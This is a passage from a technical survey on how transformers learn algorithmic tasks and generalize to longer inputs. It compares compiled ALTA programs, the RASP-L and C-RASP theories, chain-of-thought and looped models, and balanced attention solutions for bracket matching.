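| Steps of the counting program | correct only if the string has no more ones than the training strings had |
| Answers only | partly correct, but fails on strings with more ones than in training |

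Shaw and colleagues could predict these results without training anything. They delete every rule, and every condition in a rule, whose removal leaves the program's output on the training data unchanged. In the counting program, they can delete the rule for 21 ones, since no training string has that many. The reduced program shows what the training data leave undetermined. They prove that when no rule or condition can be deleted, the compiled feed-forward weights are a strict local optimum of their training objective with respect to changing one weight at a time, though training may still miss that optimum.

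These comparisons help locate the cause of a failure. If a compiled program works at every length, the architecture is not the cause. If the reduced program fails on the test strings, the training data do not determine the solution, even when they show every step. For the relative-position program, the reduced version works and so does a network trained on the steps, but networks trained only on answers behave differently, so the answers are too weak a signal. The experiments don't show that a whole transformer could learn parity from the steps, because the compiler still supplied the attention weights.

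The result also counts against the idea that training favors the program with the fewest rules. The reduced sequential program has 7 rules and the reduced counting program has 31, but transformers trained on answers behaved like the counting program, which needs only one layer. Results on SCAN were similar. The ALTA program solves SCAN completely, using up to 512 layers, and its reduced version solves the hardest test sets. Transformers trained on the answers did poorly on those sets, and adding layers, up to 256 each in the encoder and decoder, didn't help.

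### Short programs as predictors

If training favors some constructions over others, a theory might predict which ones. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a transformer will probably handle longer inputs than it saw in training if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. They also required the training data to be varied enough that no shorter program fits the data but fails on other inputs.

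RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP that has no loops and uses only small integers. A program may compare two positions or step to the next one, but it may not do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the text. These restrictions are meant to exclude operations that a transformer can represent in principle but is unlikely to learn.

Zhou and colleagues wrote short programs for four tasks: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Models trained on these tasks handled inputs longer than those in training. Models trained to count on sequences of 60 or more tokens were almost perfect up to 150. The researchers found no short program for parity, addition or copying a string with repeated symbols, and models trained on these three tasks failed on longer inputs.

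The idea also correctly predicted a result that a rival theory got wrong. Models had to decide whether 20 bits were all ones, but the last five bits were always ones in training. The rival theory, which favors low-degree polynomials, predicts that a model will ignore those five bits. A one-line RASP-L program searches the whole string for a zero. The trained model did the same and scored 100 percent when the only zero was among the last five bits.

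A weakness of the theory is that nobody has fully formalized RASP-L, so failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. A more thorough search might find one and show that a prediction counted as successful was wrong.

### A theorem about longer inputs

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, for which such proofs are possible. A C-RASP program can move information between positions only by counting the earlier positions that have some property. It can add, subtract and compare these counts. To compute majority, it compares the number of ones with the number of zeros. Huang and colleagues also let a program check a periodic property of a position, such as whether it is even, and look a fixed distance back.

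If a C-RASP program solves the task, an idealized form of training provably succeeds on inputs longer than the training inputs. For each $n$, the procedure picks a transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length $n/2$ and has nearly the smallest possible penalty. The penalty covers the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and attention between distant positions. Because a C-RASP program exists, the penalty stays bounded as $n$ grows, which leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the procedure drops it once the training inputs reach that length. When $n$ is large enough, only correct algorithms remain, so the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length $n$.

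In the networks the theorem covers, only about $\log N$ bits can pass from the first half of a text to the second. Copying an arbitrary string of $N$ bits needs all $N$, so these networks can't do it. They can't do addition either, for a similar reason. Parity is also outside C-RASP, even with the extra position operations.

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The predictions held on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages. The models learned the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. One of those four is simple enough for a two-state automaton to recognize. It contains the strings of a, b and e whose last symbol other than e is b. Complexity classes such as TC⁰ don't explain the failures, since they contain all 17 languages.

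Huang and colleagues searched for training settings that worked on lengths up to 100, twice the training length. This makes the successes slightly less impressive than they look, and the failures more convincing because they occurred despite the search.

Their theorem doesn't specify how long the training strings have to be. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), no algorithm can compute a bound on this length for C-RASP in general. A restricted, finite-precision version has a bound, but it grows exponentially. The same paper still calls C-RASP the most predictive account its authors know of, and it obtains polynomial bounds by measuring length after compressing repeated parts of a string. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) describes an extension, C\*-RASP, whose guarantee also covers vocabularies that grow during training but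 still assumes an idealized learner.

### Hits and misses

Later tests on regular languages support the theory. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), models trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate at lengths up to 500 on languages in C-RASP but got steadily worse on languages outside it.

Altabaa and colleagues compared C-RASP with six other theories on a wider set of tasks. They trained small transformers from scratch and tested them at the training length. They then tested models trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 at sizes up to 256. They also tested five pretrained language models that had to answer without reasoning first. The table shows how many outcomes some of the theories predicted. The last row is a baseline calculated from the same outcomes.

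| Theory | Training length (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16) | Pretrained models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Masked transformers with unique hard attention | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| TC⁰ | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Calling every task hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP does best among the seven theories and clearly beats the baseline for small models. For pretrained models, calling every task hard would have been more accurate than any of the theories.

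Its three misses on longer inputs go in both directions. C-RASP has programs for well-nested brackets of limited depth, with one or two types of bracket, but no trained model handled long strings of either kind. It has no program for a single induction-head lookup, because counting cannot match one token with another. Even so, models learned the lookup and applied it to longer inputs in 5 of 27 combinations of model size and position code. (With operations that look a fixed distance back, C-RASP can express some versions of the induction-head task, so this miss depends on the exact definitions.)

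Results depended heavily on the position code, and no code worked best on every task. For brackets of one type and unlimited depth, only one of the 27 combinations produced a model that worked up to size 256. It had no position codes and succeeded in only one run out of five. A task counts as learned in these experiments if a single model succeeds, so training can be unreliable even on a task called "easy".

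Some results also depend on the amount and kind of training data. These models learned to do two induction-head hops only on inputs of size 8 and never learned to do three. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky trained their models on new strings at every step, which is a likely reason those models learned to do 16.

### Whether steps, loops or better data close the gap

Writing out intermediate steps makes parity much easier. If a model writes the running parity after each bit, each new token depends only on the next input bit and the last parity written, so the sensitivity of each step is at most 2 at any input length. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness stayed low in this setting even at lengths of around 300.

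The format of the steps matters. Zhou and colleagues put a letter before each input bit as a label. For a0b0c1d1e0, the model writes + for even, then c− because the 1 at c makes the count of 1s odd, then d+ because the 1 at d makes it even again. All models trained on up to 40 bits were perfect on 50 bits. But for finding the most frequent symbol, writing out steps lowered the model's accuracy. The steps looked natural to a person, but producing them required a more complicated RASP-L program than the original task did.

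Written steps also help pretrained models. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most of the task settings in Altabaa and colleagues' tests up to size 128. Computing with written steps is different from the one-pass constructions, so this success doesn't mean that training has found the one-pass weights.

A looped network can take extra steps without outputting the intermediate results. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), the training procedure matches the number of passes to the difficulty of the problem and checks only the final answer. This worked better than the baseline methods on longer inputs for tasks such as parity, addition and copying. The result suggests that training may not need to supply every intermediate value if the model runs for the right number of steps.

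More detailed targets can help without changing the architecture. Altabaa and colleagues' models failed to learn whether a graph contains a given edge from feedback on the final answer alone, but could learn it with feedback on every edge.

Changing the mix of training examples can help too. Zhou and colleagues trained models to add numbers, using position labels and writing the answer from the left as usual. Random pairs of numbers rarely need a carry to pass through many digits, and models trained on them failed on longer sums that did. When the researchers made short and long chains of carries equally common, the models learned to handle long chains in longer numbers. This experiment changed only how often each kind of example appeared, so it is evidence for varied data and not for a curriculum in the strict sense, which would present easy examples before hard ones.

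### Many solutions to one bracket problem

Even a model that has learned a task perfectly may not use the construction a researcher has in mind. The textbook way to check brackets of several types is to keep a stack of open brackets, and a known two-layer construction imitates this with attention. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that many other attention patterns work equally well.

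For two-layer networks with a simple first layer, the paper gives an exact condition for predicting the next bracket optimally at any length. The second layer's attention must be balanced, which roughly means that an opening bracket and its partner cancel each other. They must cancel because a completed pair doesn't affect which brackets may come next.

Many patterns are balanced in this sense. Suppose there is one type of bracket, each opening bracket contributes $+1$ and each closing bracket $-1$, and the weights need not be normalized. For the string "(()", equal weights give $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. Doubling the weights of the inner pair gives $1 + 2 - 2 = 1$. Both sums show that one bracket is still open, and neither pattern looks like a stack.

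The attention patterns of trained networks typically did not match the stack construction. The balance condition was still useful, because adding a training term that rewarded balanced attention improved results on longer strings.

This limits what a researcher can conclude from examining a single attention pattern or weight matrix, as the "myopic" methods in the title do. A model without the stack pattern may still have learned the brackets in another way.

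A property that every solution must have is a better hypothesis about a trained model than one particular set of weights. For brackets, the balance condition is such a property, at least within the class of networks the theorem covers. For parity on long strings, a transformer without a mask must have large weights or strong magnification in its normalization layers. A trained model that lacks the required property must fail to compute the function at some lengths, whatever its attention patterns look like.

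Comparing constructions on inputs where they give different outputs also helps here. The models that Shaw and colleagues trained on parity answers fail in the same way as the counting program, so a search of their internals should start with how they obtain and store the count.
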